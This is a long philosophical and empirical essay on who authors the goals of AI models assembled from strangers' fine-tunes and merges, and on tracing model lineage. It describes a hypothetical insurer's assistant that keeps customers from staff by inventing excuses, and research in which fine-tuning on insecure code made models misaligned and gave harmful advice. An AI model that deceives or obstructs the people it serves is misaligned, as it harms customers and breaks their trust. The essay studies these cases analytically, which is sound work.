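Like Hayek's examples, a model built by strangers is a result of human action. Those examples show that complicated, orderly things can arise without an author, which removes one reason for insisting that the model's goal must have one. They don't show that any particular trait arose that way. Hayek admired undesigned orders such as language, which suits its speakers because millions of them keep adjusting to one another and drop what doesn't work. That admiration doesn't carry over to the insurer's assistant, because the customer with the water damage had no way to adjust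 Olga's merge.

Preston asks whether an unplanned path from a kitchen to a vegetable garden becomes an artefact when someone notices it and approves of it, or only when someone sweeps the leaves off. For authorship, it matters whether the approval has any effect. It has none if a manager at the insurer enjoys the shorter queues but would have left the assistant alone anyway. It does have an effect if, to keep the queues short, the manager stops an engineer from repairing the assistant, which is comparable to sweeping the path. If this manager wants customers kept from the staff as a means to shorter queues, then from that point on the assistant has its goal because of the manager's purpose, even though it acquired the goal by accident.

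### Whether a system's purpose is what it does

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and leading figure in cybernetics (the study of control in machines, organisms and organisations), is known for the slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are "precisely what it was designed to do". The purpose of the insurer's assistant would then be to keep customers from reaching staff, whatever the insurer says.

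The blogger Scott Alexander objected to the slogan in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does* (2025), published on Astral Codex Ten. A cancer hospital tries to cure as many patients as it can, but this is difficult, and it cures only two-thirds of them. He argued that the slogan would make curing two-thirds the hospital's purpose. It would also make the purpose of New York's buses to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, which is a side effect of running them.

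So many readers disagreed that Alexander answered them in a second post, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One reader took the slogan as a rule for outside observers, who can't tell which results anyone intended and should therefore treat the system as a black box. Another quoted the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who thought people should deduce a system's purpose from its behaviour and not from its stated goals. A third recalled that Beer's clients would defend failing systems by repeating what they were supposed to achieve. On this reading, people who keep a system going when they know its results have tacitly accepted those results as its purpose. Alexander agreed that the slogan makes sense for an undesigned system with no humans in it, but otherwise saw no reason to give up the ordinary meaning of "purpose".

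Alexander's best argument is that we can predict what a cancer hospital would do by assuming it aims to cure as many patients as possible, but not by assuming it aims to cure two-thirds of them. The hospital would probably adopt a cheap and easy way of curing more patients. If its cure rate were about to rise to 70% and somebody proposed a way to bring it back down to 66%, the hospital would fire them.

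The same kind of test supports Beer's description of the insurer's assistant. The assistant finds a new excuse whenever the old one fails, so in this respect what it does is what it is trying to do. But it doesn't follow that the insurer or anyone else is trying to do it. Dash's recommendation makes that inference by adding the word "designed". Meadows's advice avoids this mistake if we read it as advice about the system and not about the people behind it.

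For the people, another reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, offered a test based on the Catholic principle of double effect. Would they happily switch to getting the good result without the bad one? An insurer that would welcome a free repair to the assistant never had the assistant's goal. Alexander thought the test would be hard to apply to an organisation. A charity's donors, board and junior staff might all be willing to stop paying the chief executive, but the chief executive wouldn't be. Ruth, Karim and Olga, however, can each answer the question separately. Answering no wouldn't by itself make any of them an author.

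### What the accounts imply for the three cases

None of the traits in the three experiments has turned out to be a goal, so there is strictly no goal for anyone to have authored. One can still ask what purpose each trait serves, and the accounts give different answers. In the merge case, the figures are for plain averaging:

| Account | Harmful answers after insecure code | Tenth generation's preference for owls | Refusing in the merged model | Loss of grading in the merged model |
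|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | By-product | By-product, unless the teacher's maker wanted it to spread | Purpose of the refusal fine-tuner | Nobody's purpose |
| History of selection | No function | No function | Refusing such prompts | No function |
| Present use | A fault to programmers, useful to safety researchers | A quirk to most users | Useful where people want a filter | A fault where people want grades |
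| Beer's slogan, taken literally | To misbehave on 5.9% of general questions | To name owls 21.1% of the time | To refuse 81.1% of adversarial prompts | To grade 12.7% of prompts correctly |

The answers in the last row are as odd as the answer about the cancer hospital, and for the same reason. Nobody would have objected if the merged model had graded more prompts correctly.

In the insecure-code case, Betley and colleagues wanted a model that wrote insecure code, and it also gave harmful advice, which they had not intended. If a researcher now trains a model on the same 6,000 examples to get a misaligned model to study, the misalignment is that researcher's goal, even though the data and the behaviour could be identical in both experiments.

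Fine-tuning strengthened whatever made insecure code more probable. If the persona explanation is correct, this included a malicious character, so training selected for that character because it helped produce the code. Training did not select for the advice about antifreeze, because no training example called for such advice. The advice was a by-product, like the sound a heart makes when it pumps blood.

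In the owl case, Vo and colleagues deliberately taught the first teachers to name owls, so that preference belongs to them. They ran the later generations to find out whether it would last, which doesn't mean they wanted it to. If a different stranger had trained each generation, whether the tenth generation's preference belonged to the first stranger would depend on what that person wanted. Someone who wanted a chatbot for a birdwatching club would be responsible only for the teacher's preference. Someone who wanted to get owls into as many models as possible would be responsible for the tenth generation's preference too, even though everyone in between had seen only numbers. The people in between wouldn't even count as scribes in Bonaventure's sense, because a scribe intends to copy the text. Nobody selected for owls along the way either, since the filter checked only the format of the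 answers.

Refusal in the merge case comes closest to being a single contributor's goal. If different people had made the two fine-tunes and the merge, the person who trained the refusal model would have wanted refusals and selected for them, and the merged model would refuse because of that training. The extra refusals of harmless prompts would still be unintended by-products.

No one intended the loss of grading, and Alexander describes a similar situation in San Francisco. Some groups there build shelters for homeless people, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into shelters. Each group does roughly what it says it does, and their efforts partly cancel out. Alexander thinks that anyone who treats the groups as one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness will understand them less. The merged model is a clearer example because its contributors didn't disagree.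 The person who merged the models presumably wanted the grades as well as the refusals, and included the refusal model for its refusals. The refusing therefore matches the purposes of two people, and those purposes help explain it, even if the two people had never heard of each other.

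## Testing whether the contributors hold the goal together

The person who trained the refusal model and the person who merged it both wanted refusals, but that doesn't mean they held this goal together. *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (Ludwig, 2007) quotes an example from the philosopher John Searle that illustrates the difference. People are sitting around a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to the same shelter. Each of them intends to reach it, whatever the others do. On another day, the same people perform the same movements in an outdoor ballet. Only the dancers are doing something together, though a passer-by might not notice any difference.

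If Ruth, Karim, Olga and the insurer are like the dancers, the assistant's goal could belong to all of them jointly, even if none of them is its sole author. If they are like the people running from the rain, their separate actions merely led to the same result.

### What it takes to share an intention

Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (2010, first published in 1990) holds that people who act together have a special kind of intention, usually called a we-intention. No collection of intentions of the form "I intend to do this" adds up to one. Searle doesn't believe in group minds, so he places each we-intention in one person's head, which means that someone can have one by mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, I think I am helping you push your stalled car, but you are only stretching your calves before a run, so I have a we-intention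 that you don't share.

Michael Bratman thinks that ordinary intentions are enough if they are connected in the right way. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, describes two people who share an intention to travel to Boston:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out taking the other person there in the boot of a car.
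3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each will keep this intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

The travellers can have different reasons for going. Bratman claims only that these conditions are sufficient for a shared intention, not necessary, and he does not address larger groups. Contributors who do not meet the conditions might therefore still share an intention in some other way.

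Margaret Gilbert's account is stricter. Gilbert (2009) argues in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that people share an intention only when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". Gilbert (2022) explains in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* that a joint commitment normally arises when everyone openly expresses readiness for it and this is common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows that everyone has done so, knows that the others know it, and so on. From then on, they owe it to one another to do their parts, and nobody can withdraw without the others' agreement. If Marta and José are walking to the bank together and José suddenly stops, Marta is entitled to demand an explanation.

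Gilbert also thinks a group can have a goal that none of its members personally has. Marta and José may each secretly hope to give up the trip, and plan to do so by starting a quarrel halfway, in her case, and complaining about his knee, in his. Getting to the bank is still their collective goal, because they committed themselves to it.

### Strangers who build on each other's models

Ruth can't intend to achieve something partly through Karim's intentions if she doesn't know that he exists. Olga knows about both of them, or at least about their files, but that isn't enough. Ludwig discusses another of Searle's examples, in which Smith pours the ingredients for a hollandaise sauce while Jones stirs. If each is only taking advantage of what the other happens to be doing, they are not making the sauce together, even though both want it and help to produce it. Olga took advantage of Ruth's and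 Karim's work in much the same way, and they didn't even know that anyone was building the system.

Ruth and Karim don't seem to have a joint goal on Gilbert's account, even though the account can cover people who don't know of each other as individuals. Publishing a model for anyone to alter is arguably an open expression of readiness, but Ruth has expressed readiness to let strangers use her work, which is different from readiness to pursue a goal with them. If Karim deleted his model tomorrow, she would have no standing to complain.

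Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, looked for collaboration on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They found that people mostly come there to use models rather than create them together, and they call the groups that form around models "user communities, not developer communities". Only 8.5% of the models had any discussion or proposed changes, and many comments asked for help or access. Programmers on an open-source project can keep editing the same code and argue over a single line, but a model is usually the finished result of a training run, and outsiders can do little to it except improve its documentation.

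Licences create obligations between strangers without giving them a common project. For example, Choksi and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for its Llama 3 model requires fine-tuned versions to include "Llama 3" in their names. Some contributors haven't agreed to anything. The maker of OrangeMix, a popular family of merged models for drawing anime, acknowledges that many of its ingredients use a leaked model. Whoever trained that model can hardly have expressed readiness to join in.

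Some projects are exceptions. Users of Geneformer, a model for analysing gene activity, have contributed substantial technical changes, and the research group EleutherAI has many contributors, who talk to each other mostly on the chat platform Discord. People in such projects could easily share an intention by Bratman's or Gilbert's standards. These projects also show why an empty discussion page doesn't prove that contributors never planned anything, since they may have planned elsewhere.

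### Whether a looser common aim is enough

Ruth, Karim and Olga might all say that they want to make open models better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Searle's counterexample to the idea that this is enough for them to hold the goal together. The graduates of a business school have all learned that people help humanity by pursuing their own profit. Each sets out to help humanity this way, believing that the others will too. They have a common aim and know it, but they aren't cooperating. A group also doesn't necessarily hold an attitude just because all its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives Gilbert's example of a philosophy department whose members all believe that eating meat is immoral but are afraid to say so. It would be odd to call this the department's view.

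Even an agreement among the contributors to improve open models would not make the assistant's goal a joint one. Two people who share an intention to travel to Boston don't share an intention to lose a suitcase on the way. Improving open models is too general an aim to match the goal of keeping an insurer's customers from its staff, and few people would regard that goal as an improvement. An agreement to build assistants that never hand a customer over to a human would come much closer to matching it.

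Some philosophers think that people can act jointly without intending the result. The Stanford entry considers people whose separate activities together cause severe environmental damage, and notes a dispute over whether they damage the environment together. Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, asks whether small children and some animals, which don't make plans, can share agency. These are reasons not to treat planning as the only way to act together. However, the children interact with one another, which Ruth and Karim never did, and even if the polluters cause the damage jointly, it isn't their purpose. In that sense, the contributors may have jointly produced the assistant's goal without being its joint authors.

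### Groups with purposes of their own

The insurer and the company that trained the base model are contributors too, and each consists of many people. Such a company can be a group agent, an organised group that forms and acts on attitudes of its own. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) gives the best-known account, which applies List's general conditions for agency to groups. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that the members don't have to share the group's beliefs or desires.

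The two can differ when a group votes. Suppose three managers at the insurer must decide whether the assistant should steer customers away from phoning. They agree that it should do so only if it can settle most claims and the phone line is too expensive.

| Manager | Can the assistant settle most claims? | Is the telephone line too expensive? | Steer customers away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
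| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities accept both reasons but reject the conclusion that follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The insurer can vote on the conclusion and contradict its own reasons, or vote on the reasons and do what two of its three managers oppose. With three reasons instead of two, a group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit proved that no voting method meeting a few natural conditions can always avoid such contradictions.

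Pettit argues that groups that vote on the reasons and stick to the result can have minds of their own. The Stanford entry raises the objection that the members may simply intend to keep the group consistent, in which case their intentions explain everything and no group mind is needed. Attribution doesn't depend on who is right. If the insurer follows the reasons it voted for and has the assistant built to steer customers away, the insurer is the author of that goal. An investigator who only asked the managers what they wanted would hear two of the three say they were against it, so the investigator should also read the minutes.

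The employees don't have to care about the company's purpose either. The Stanford entry describes a graduate student whose research grant exists because the United States wants to win the space race, but who only wants a career and a way to pay the mortgage. Similarly, an AI laboratory's purpose may explain why a model has a trait even if the engineer who trained it is indifferent to that purpose.

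A laboratory usually qualifies as a group agent because it has procedures for making, remembering and correcting decisions. An organised volunteer project may qualify for the same reason, but a lineage probably doesn't. Merging combines models' parameters, not the judgements of the people who trained them, although it can look like a vote and the merged model may do something that none of the original models did. The resemblance to a vote is especially close with TIES, which adds up the positive and negative changes before choosing a sign. But if the merged model contradicts what the contributors wanted, they have no procedure for noticing or correcting this.

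### Laws with many authors

Courts face a similar problem when they ask, as they often do, what a legislature intended by an unclear law that hundreds of people voted on. In *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that this question makes no sense. Members of Congress vote for the same bill for different reasons. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, so that the winner depends on the order of the votes. In that case, the law shows which proposal survived the procedure, but not what Congress as a whole wanted.

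Several scholars have tried to defend the idea of legislative intent. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who write together as McNollgast, proposed looking at the legislators whose support a bill needed and at what they said while negotiating it. In *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), the legal philosopher Richard Ekins argued that legislators share a standing intention to make law by certain procedures, and that each bill sets out a plan that they adopt by voting for it, even if their reasons differ. The Stanford entry likewise allows that rival parties can pass a law together even when each finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

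I think Ekins's reply is stronger, but it can't support the idea of a joint goal behind the insurer's assistant. Legislators have the same text in front of them and know that their votes will turn it into law. Ruth and Karim never saw the merged model, and nobody approved it on their behalf. A lineage is therefore even more of a "they" than Congress. McNollgast's advice is easier to apply, because the model could reach customers only if Olga and the insurer each chose it, and they may have written down why.

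### Dividing one action among several people

The linguist Nick Enfield and the anthropologist Paul Kockelman, who edited *Distributed Agency* (2017), question whether an action needs a single agent. One person may plan it, another carry it out and a third answer for it. For example, a speechwriter drafts an apology, an ambassador reads it aloud, and the government has to stand by it. Each had a different part, so arguing about which of them really apologised would be pointless.

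This describes the insurer's assistant fairly well. Ruth and Karim shaped how it talks, Olga put the pieces together, and the insurer presented it to customers and receives their complaints. But the people behind the apology were all carrying out one plan. With the assistant, nobody had the planner's role, because nobody planned to keep customers from the staff. Dividing agency this way helps describe what each contributor did, but it doesn't identify a purpose behind keeping customers from the staff.

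### When a group behaves like a single agent

Jørgensen and colleagues leave aside what people think or agree to and look only at what they do. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, applied to groups. Their test works as follows:

1. Build a detailed causal model that includes each member's decisions and how each member would respond if the others or the environment changed.
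2. Build a simpler model in which a single decision-maker replaces some or all of the members, with rules for translating outcomes and changes of circumstance from the detailed model into the simpler one.
3. Make a change *y* in the detailed model and translate the outcome. Then make the translated change, ω(*y*), in the simpler model. The two results must have the same probabilities for every change that the rules cover.
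4. Check whether the single decision-maker always chooses what is best for some utility. If so, the group behaves like one agent with that utility.

Any behaviour is consistent with an agent being indifferent to everything, so Jørgensen and colleagues also require the decision-maker to behave differently in at least some circumstances.

Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and is scored only on the accuracy of its predictions. The actor chooses an action and is scored only on the critic's prediction, so neither part has the reward itself as its goal.

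Suppose such a system chooses routes for a delivery van, and the reward is a tip. The van arrives early 90% of the time by the motorway and 20% of the time by the back road. Customers tip for 60% of early deliveries and 10% of late ones. The chance of a tip is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 by the motorway and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 by the back road. An accurate critic predicts these figures, and the actor chooses the motorway.

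Now suppose customers start coming home later, and tip for 10% of early deliveries and 60% of late ones. The chance of a tip falls to 0.15 by the motorway and rises to 0.50 by the back road. The critic changes its predictions and the actor changes its route. A single agent that wanted tips would have chosen the same route as the pair both before and after the change. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a version with two actions and two possible states, this match holds whatever the probabilities are. The pair therefore behaves like one agent that wants the reward, though neither the actor nor the critic wants it.

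The proof assumes that the critic is always accurate. If someone stopped the critic from updating its predictions, the van would stay on the motorway and earn fewer tips. The translation rules don't cover that kind of interference, so the simpler model is reliable only if nobody tampers with the critic.

Members can also share a goal without behaving like one agent. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Two contributors might face this kind of choice between an old file format and a better new one. If both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they may never switch. A single agent in charge of both choices would pick the new format. The two contributors would pass the test if each expected the other to adapt.

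### How voting rules affect the result

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the old levels, or their average where the outcome was random.

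| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments make it worthwhile for citizens to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit to them. Under the random-dictator rule, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the country. Each dictator has stable preferences, but the country doesn't, because the next draw may pick somebody else. Part of the error also comes from the draw itself, which no model of the country could predict.

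The simulation is deliberately simple, and the researchers present it as a proof of concept. But it shows that whether people form something like a single agent can depend on how they combine their decisions as well as on what they want. A model that passes from stranger to stranger, each of whom does what they like with it, is more like the random dictator than the median vote.

Another of their results applies more directly to Ruth, Karim and Olga. If the members of a group never adjust to changes in their circumstances, the group can't be an agent in any interesting sense, provided that the simpler model keeps all the information the group's decision depends on. The three of them finished their work and moved on, so none of them would do anything differently if the insurer hired more staff or changed its telephone number. The assistant does adjust, by finding new excuses, but that is evidence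 about the assistant's goal, not about a goal of the people who made it.

### A group goal that no member shares

Contributors who keep working could be different. Suppose people rate chat models on a site where developers compete for the highest rating. Users give better ratings after long conversations without noticing that they do, and the developers look only at the ratings. If the site banned models from ending every reply with a question, the developers would try other changes and keep whichever ones raised their ratings. Many of the changes they kept would make conversations longer again.

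One could predict this by treating the developers and users as a single agent that wants long conversations. The ratings would correspond to the critic and the developers to the actor. The group might pass the behavioural test even if every developer wanted only a high rating and every user only a pleasant chat. Jørgensen and colleagues have not tried their test on a real site of this kind, so this remains only a possibility.

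Saying that these people hold the goal together would be misleading. Marta and José also have a collective goal that neither personally wants, but they agreed to it and can hold each other to account, whereas the developers and users haven't agreed to anything. Passing the test would still be informative, because it would suggest that removing one developer or banning one trick won't get rid of the trait, but changing the ratings might. It wouldn't identify anyone who had the goal in mind or settle whether such a group could be blamed.

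### The insecure-code case

Betley and colleagues planned their experiment together, so they probably shared an intention to train a model on insecure code and see what it reported about itself. They didn't share an intention to make it recommend antifreeze, since that surprised all of them. OpenAI, which made GPT-4o, is a group agent with its own purposes, but nothing suggests that misalignment was one of them. The company and the researchers therefore had no joint purpose of making the model misaligned.

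After the researchers learned of the effect, they fine-tuned models on numbers such as 666 to find out whether these would also cause misalignment. This time, they were trying together to produce it. The same people can therefore share an intention to produce a trait in one experiment without having shared it in an earlier one.

### The owl case

Vo and colleagues jointly intended to teach the first models to name owls and to find out whether the preference would last. If ten strangers had trained the ten generations instead, they couldn't have shared an intention to pass the preference on, because those in the middle wouldn't have known it existed.

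The lineage doesn't behave like an agent that wants to spread a preference for owls either. When the filter removed most of the fourth teacher's output, no model in the lineage passed the preference on in another way.

### The merge case

If strangers had made the two fine-tunes and the merge, the refusals would not be a joint purpose, because the person who trained the refusal model wouldn't know about the person who merged it. The person who did the merge would be like Jones, who sees that someone is already pouring and starts to stir.

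Suppose instead that all three had agreed to build a model that refuses adversarial prompts and grades harm. They would then share an intention that covers the refusals, and losing the grading would be a failure to carry it out. One would then expect them to try other weights or train the merged model again. If they saw the grades disappear and did nothing, that would be a reason to doubt that they had shared the aim of keeping the grades.

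## Finding out who contributed to a model

Even if the goal of the insurer's assistant belongs to no contributor or group of contributors, it still came from their work. An investigator can therefore ask who took part instead of what people wanted. Taking part leaves traces, such as an uploaded file or a change in the parameters, which may make this question easier to answer. But the insurer has only Olga's model, and unless Olga recorded what she combined, nothing on the model's page shows that Ruth or Karim contributed.

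### How large lineages are, and how much of them people record

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. By July 2026, the site held about 2.9 million repositories, each containing one model's page and files, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

IBM's Granite 3.1 has one of the smaller families that Laufer and colleagues describe, with 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen direct children are quantized copies, which store the same parameters less precisely to save memory. Only two of the eighteen have descendants of their own. Some other families have chains of nearly 40 generations.

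These figures cover only the parents that people recorded, and Hugging Face neither requires these records nor checks them. Bin Adil and Aamir put the share of models with no documented parent at more than 60%, an estimate from *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025). That paper also reports that fewer than 30% of model pages name a parent, so the true share may be higher.

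*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) found no recorded parent for about 60% of the models that handle both images and text. Some of these models have no parent because somebody trained them from scratch, but many others probably do have one, since developers often build such models around an existing language model.

Where documentation exists, it tends to be less detailed for derived models than for their parents. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card (the document describing a model) is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Information about training data is also getting scarcer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed training data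 fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

A full list of contributors would also include people who never touched the parameters. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) distinguishes thirteen ways in which one model or dataset can influence another. For example, a model may write training data for a new model, filter its data, or rate its answers. The researchers traced the ancestry of fifteen model families by hand and recorded 2,778 such links, some of them nine steps back. They found 681 models, datasets and other sources for the OLMo 3 family alone. The record is incomplete because they stopped tracing at any website, online AI service or other large general-purpose model.

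Relations between companies are no easier to reconstruct. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses news articles, press releases and company blogs to map about 9,700 organisations, but such documents leave out private deals.

### How evidence of restrictions disappears

Some licences restrict how a model may be used, for example by forbidding surveillance. If someone alters the model and republishes it without restating the restriction, the restriction is no longer visible. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used such restrictions to measure how long information survives in a lineage.

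The researchers collected the public details of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between parent and child models. They wrote a program to find ethical-use restrictions in licence texts. In a test on 200 licences, 96% of the restrictions it reported were real, and it found 91% of the restrictions present. They started from 1,916 restricted models with no recorded parent and traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away.

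The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, about 59% of children still show a restriction, compared with 35% of grandchildren and 20% of great-grandchildren.

A missing restriction could mean that a contributor chose a more permissive licence, or that nobody recorded the terms. Xu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the public record was good enough to distinguish the two. They counted a model as impossible to judge if its own licence or an ancestor's was missing or unclear, or if it merged restricted and unrestricted models and there was too little evidence to determine which terms applied. They could judge only 38% of models one step from the source. The share they could judge was sometimes above 50% between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh.

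They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because from there on, at least 80% of descendants are impossible to judge from public records. Most direct children already fail the test, though the name suggests that records are reasonably good until the seventh step. Under the rule about ancestors, a single gap anywhere above a model makes it fail, so long chains are likely to fail. The rule is reasonable for investigators, who need every link to trace a restriction to its origin.

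Where licences are visible, they often change between a model and the models derived from it. In 15% of the parent–child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, the two models had different licences, and most changes were from restrictive to permissive. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires people to pass its terms on to anyone who receives a derived model, but developers who replace it most often choose one of two standard licences with no such terms.

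For comparison, Xu and colleagues studied the Python Package Index, a public collection of software packages. They started from packages with strict licences, which require derived software to stay equally open, and scored the licences of packages that depend on them from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (strict). The average fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. The two declines aren't directly comparable, because this scale measures how strict a licence is, not whether anyone can find it. The difference in shape is still informative, because a package has to include a machine-readable list of the other packages it needs, whereas Olga's merged model works without any mention of Ruth or Karim.

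Xu and colleagues also simulated possible remedies. One rule would give a model with no stated licence the strictest licence among its ancestors. Even if the site applied this rule to half of such models, the horizon would stay at seven steps, because many lineages contain no stated licence to inherit. Requiring every model to have a licence, with a restrictive default, would move the horizon to about 20 steps on average if the site enforced the rule for three-quarters of models. However, a default licence would only fill the gap in the record, without showing what the earlier contributors had wanted.

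These figures measure the decay of documents, not of behaviour. Someone can delete a notice against military use without changing the model's parameters, or copy the notice unchanged after training the model for military use. In the owl case, a preference survived ten generations although no document recorded it. Xu and colleagues also stress that a restriction can remain legally binding after it has disappeared from the public record.

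### Reading parentage from the parameters

Contributors leave a record of a model's origins in its parameters without trying to. Fine-tuning usually changes the parameters so little that they remain nearly identical to the original model's, while two models trained separately have unrelated parameters, even if they share the same design. Bin Adil and Aamir compared the parameters of a heavily compressed copy of Mistral-7B with those of the original and found a cosine similarity of 0.998. With an unrelated model of the same shape, it was 0.003. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes reconstructing a family graph of over 500 models from their parameters alone.

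Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, makes a fingerprint of a model, which is a small sample of its parameters plus some statistics about them. It works in four steps:

1. Choose which parameters to read. For each large block of parameters, a fixed rule picks 32 stretches of 16,384 numbers. The rule depends only on the block's place in the network and its size, so two models of the same shape give samples from exactly the same positions.
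2. Download only those parts. For a model with seven billion parameters, this means 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.
3. Compare the fingerprint with those of 37 known base models in four ways. One is the similarity of the sampled parameters. Another is how much the parameters vary within each layer, a pattern that survives heavier training.
4. Turn the results into a probability. The tool reports a parent only at 0.90 or above and calls anything between 0.50 and 0.90 inconclusive.

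They tested it on models whose parentage the publishing organisations had documented. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates for all 13 models in the main test, and it labelled none of 107 unrelated pairs as related. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. The test was small, so even a method that wrongly labelled almost 3% of unrelated pairs as related would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 107. The test also left out the cases that are hardest to rule out, such as a descendant of one Mistral model paired with a different version of Mistral.

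In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) use both parameters and behaviour to test whether one model came from another. Let θ_P be the parameters of the supposed parent, θ_C those of the supposed child, and θ₀ those from which the parent's training started. They build a third model with parameters θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C, meant to capture what the child changed or forgot. If the child came from that parent, its knowledge and the third model's should together match the parent's. For language models, they check this by asking all three the same 300 questions, five times each, and comparing the answers with a small trained network.

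This method identified 97% of true descendants in a Llama family and 99% in a Qwen family, and wrongly linked 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs. An older method, which uses only similarities between parameters, identified about 80% of true descendants and wrongly linked 33% and 21% of unrelated pairs.

The method can also expose people who claim too much credit, such as someone who copies the grandparent of a popular model and passes it off as the direct parent. The similarity score falls with each generation. In image-recognition models, it was typically 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, compared with at most about 0.20 for unrelated models.

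People who want to hide a model's origin can make this harder. For example, they can reorder a network's internal units, which can leave its behaviour unchanged but make a direct comparison of parameters useless. Bin Adil and Aamir include one statistic that such reordering doesn't affect, but they don't claim that their tool works against a determined adversary. The tool also found no match for a model whose makers had increased its layers from 32 to 48, although the model's parentage was public.

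### Recovering the proportions of a merge

Fingerprints can also reveal how much of each model went into a merge. Most merging methods add up the original models' parameters in certain proportions, at least approximately, so the same proportions hold for any sample of the parameters.

In the earlier example of Olga's averaging, Ruth raised a parameter by 0.4, Karim lowered it by 0.2, and the merged value was 0.1 above the base. If *a* and *b* are Ruth's and Karim's shares, then 0.4*a* − 0.2*b* = 0.1. Shares of a half each fit this equation, but so do a quarter for Ruth and nothing for Karim. Now suppose Ruth left a second parameter unchanged, Karim raised it by 0.4, and in Olga's merge it is 0.2 above the base. Then 0.4*b* = 0.2, so *b* is a half and, by the first equation, *a* is also a half.

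Real merges involve rounding and other noise, so no shares fit every parameter exactly. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore use least squares, which finds the shares with the smallest total squared error over about half a million sampled parameters. They also require the shares, including the base model's, to add up to one. If *y* is the merged model's sample, *x*₀ the base model's and *x*ᵢ those of the other candidates, this turns the problem into

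*y* − *x*₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*₀)

where each βᵢ is a candidate's share. Without the requirement, the calculation would compare models that are almost identical, and tiny errors could change the answer completely. With it, the calculation compares task vectors, which usually point in very different directions.

The maker of a model called Monarch-7B had published the shares of its parent models as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method estimated them as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it labelled the model "ambiguous" rather than a merge, because the fit was only 22% better than with the best single parent. The method requires an improvement of at least 30%, since adding even an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little.

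The method can assign shares only to the candidate models it is given. When Bin Adil and Aamir tested a descendant of Monarch-7B without listing Monarch-7B itself, the calculation gave a share of 0.44 to one of its grandparents. Similarly, an investigator who had Ruth's model but not Karim's would get misleading shares for Olga's merge. If Karim had deleted his model, the investigator might have nothing to compare unless somebody had kept its fingerprint, which takes up only about 1.5 megabytes.

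### Why a false accusation is worse than a miss

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake their tool could make, so they accept more missed relationships to avoid it. After a miss, the investigator still doesn't know where the model came from but can look for other evidence. A false match implicates someone who contributed nothing, and the investigator may stop looking for the person who did.

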